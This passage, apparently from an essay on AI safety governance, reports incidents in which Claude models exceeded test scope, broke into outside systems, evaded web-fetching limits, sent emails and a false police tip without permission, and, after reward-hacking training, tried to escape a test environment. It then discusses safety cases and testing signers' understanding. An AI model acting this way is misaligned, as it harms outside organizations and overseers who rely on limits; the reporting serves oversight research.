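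Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find those three cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. This case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so when Anthropic published its February reports on that model, it did not know that the model had already broken into somebody's system. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

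The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on August 4. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

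On October 9 Anthropic published an investigation of less severe actions by Claude during its other tests and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form was an invented tip to the police. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the names of the organizations, both at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

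Anthropic had seen behavior of this kind before. Its February report on Opus 4.6 recorded that the model had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the April system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. At that rate, 10 million responses could include nearly 1,000 cases.

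Other parts of the risk were missing:

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's position before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model takes harmful actions to complete a narrow task | Described in system cards |
| A model reasons its way past inconvenient evidence, such as signs that a "simulation" is real | Described in system cards as a general tendency |
| Someone connects a test to the internet by mistake | Left largely to the settings of the test environment, with no second safeguard |
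| The damage falls on an outside organization | Outside the main threat model in the April report, which concerned the systems of the organization using the model |

The first three rows follow Anthropic's August account, in which the company acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had recorded the model's tendencies but overlooked the place where they could do harm. The account mentions no one who had considered the two together and accepted the resulting risk. A hazard log might have helped, because its author would have seen that only a single setting separated the model from the internet.

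The October cases look closer to an accepted risk. Claude apparently had web access on purpose in at least some of them, since one group involved its page-fetching tool. Anthropic knew that its models occasionally got around restrictions and let them use live websites anyway. It had good reasons, because tests without web access are a weaker guide to how a model will behave in real use, but the owners of those websites had no part in the choice. After the investigation, Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal tests. It did so quickly, which suggests that someone asked to justify the access in writing might have restricted it sooner. Uber's managers also had remedies that were similarly easy to apply before the crash in Tempe.

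Anthropic also changed the rules for outside testers who use its models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should by default run cybersecurity tests without internet access, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits, and watch the model in real time. In the incidents, testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false and may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real, so testers should now write an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which applies even if the test is misconfigured.

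### Testing whether signers understand

A person can sign a system card of several hundred pages without understanding it, and AI can now write much of such a document. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed testing the signer's understanding as well as testing the system. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written text have made it weaker evidence.

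Under one proposal, the decision-maker writes and signs a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" and defending that claim. The signer must understand the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why the organization framed the decision that way. For each of these, the signer shows that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also state what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, a chief executive can rely on a biologist's judgment but should be able to say where and why.

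Applied to the Mythos 5.2 decision, the five abilities might lead to questions like these, which are illustrations rather than the paper's own:

| Ability | Question for the signer |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 count against the model having crossed CB-2? |
| Reason | The estimated time saved nearly doubled. Why does that not change the conclusion? |
| Predict | If we fixed the software problems that the teams reported, which scores would rise? |
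| Challenge | What is the strongest evidence in the file that the model has crossed the threshold? |
| Revise | What result in the next exercise would make you refuse to sign? |

Questions like these might have exposed the flaw in the *Challenger* seal waiver. The officials who approved it did not believe what it stated, and any of them would quickly have revealed this if asked to explain the waiver in their own words.

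Barrett and his colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and its safety argument. They have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. A busy executive could memorize answers from a briefing, and an examiner who works for that executive might be reluctant to fail them. The examiner should therefore come from outside the chain of command and ask at least some questions that nobody has seen in advance. The company should also hold the test while it can still delay the release.

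A simple trial could test whether questioning managers before they sign improves their decisions. Researchers could give managers a safety case with a serious planted flaw, question half of them about the case, and let the others decide as usual. If this helped, more of the questioned managers would refuse to sign or ask for changes. The trial would also need some sound safety cases, to check that the questions don't just make managers refuse everything.

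### Safety cases borrowed from older industries

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that using safety cases is a good idea but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method. Habli is a supporter of safety cases and has defended them against other critics.

Feakins and his colleagues' main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI often start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. In much of the work on frontier AI, the case starts with a finished model and rests on tests having found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which manufacturers test against bird strikes but which are safe mainly because of decisions engineers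 made throughout development. A case written only at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document written to justify what the company has already decided to do.

AI developers can reasonably reply that their argument has to rely more on tests at the end of development. An engineer can choose the thickness of a turbine blade and calculate the load it will bear, but nobody can choose a language model's abilities so precisely, and some become apparent only after training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems that persist because scientists don't yet agree on an answer from those in which AI practice departs from established methods, or in which companies fail to apply methods that people already agree on. Predicting a model's abilities belongs to the first group, but companies can keep a record from the start of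 development without a scientific breakthrough.

Anthropic's research supports starting a safety case before release. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems, and none of the company's ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree. Training can therefore affect the risk at release. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have. Each dismissal was a small risk acceptance, like a doctor's override of a drug alert, and a safety case begun at release would omit these decisions.

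Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and his colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides reject polished arguments assembled at the last minute, but they disagree about whether having to make an argument improves the search for evidence or biases it.

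Customers have a more immediate need for safety cases from frontier developers. The fictional robotics company had to show that its own use of a coding agent was safe, and much of its argument depended on the model inside the agent. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build on. Under the NHS standards, software makers are already expected to supply such safety cases. A frontier developer could start with uses that many customers share, such as writing code.
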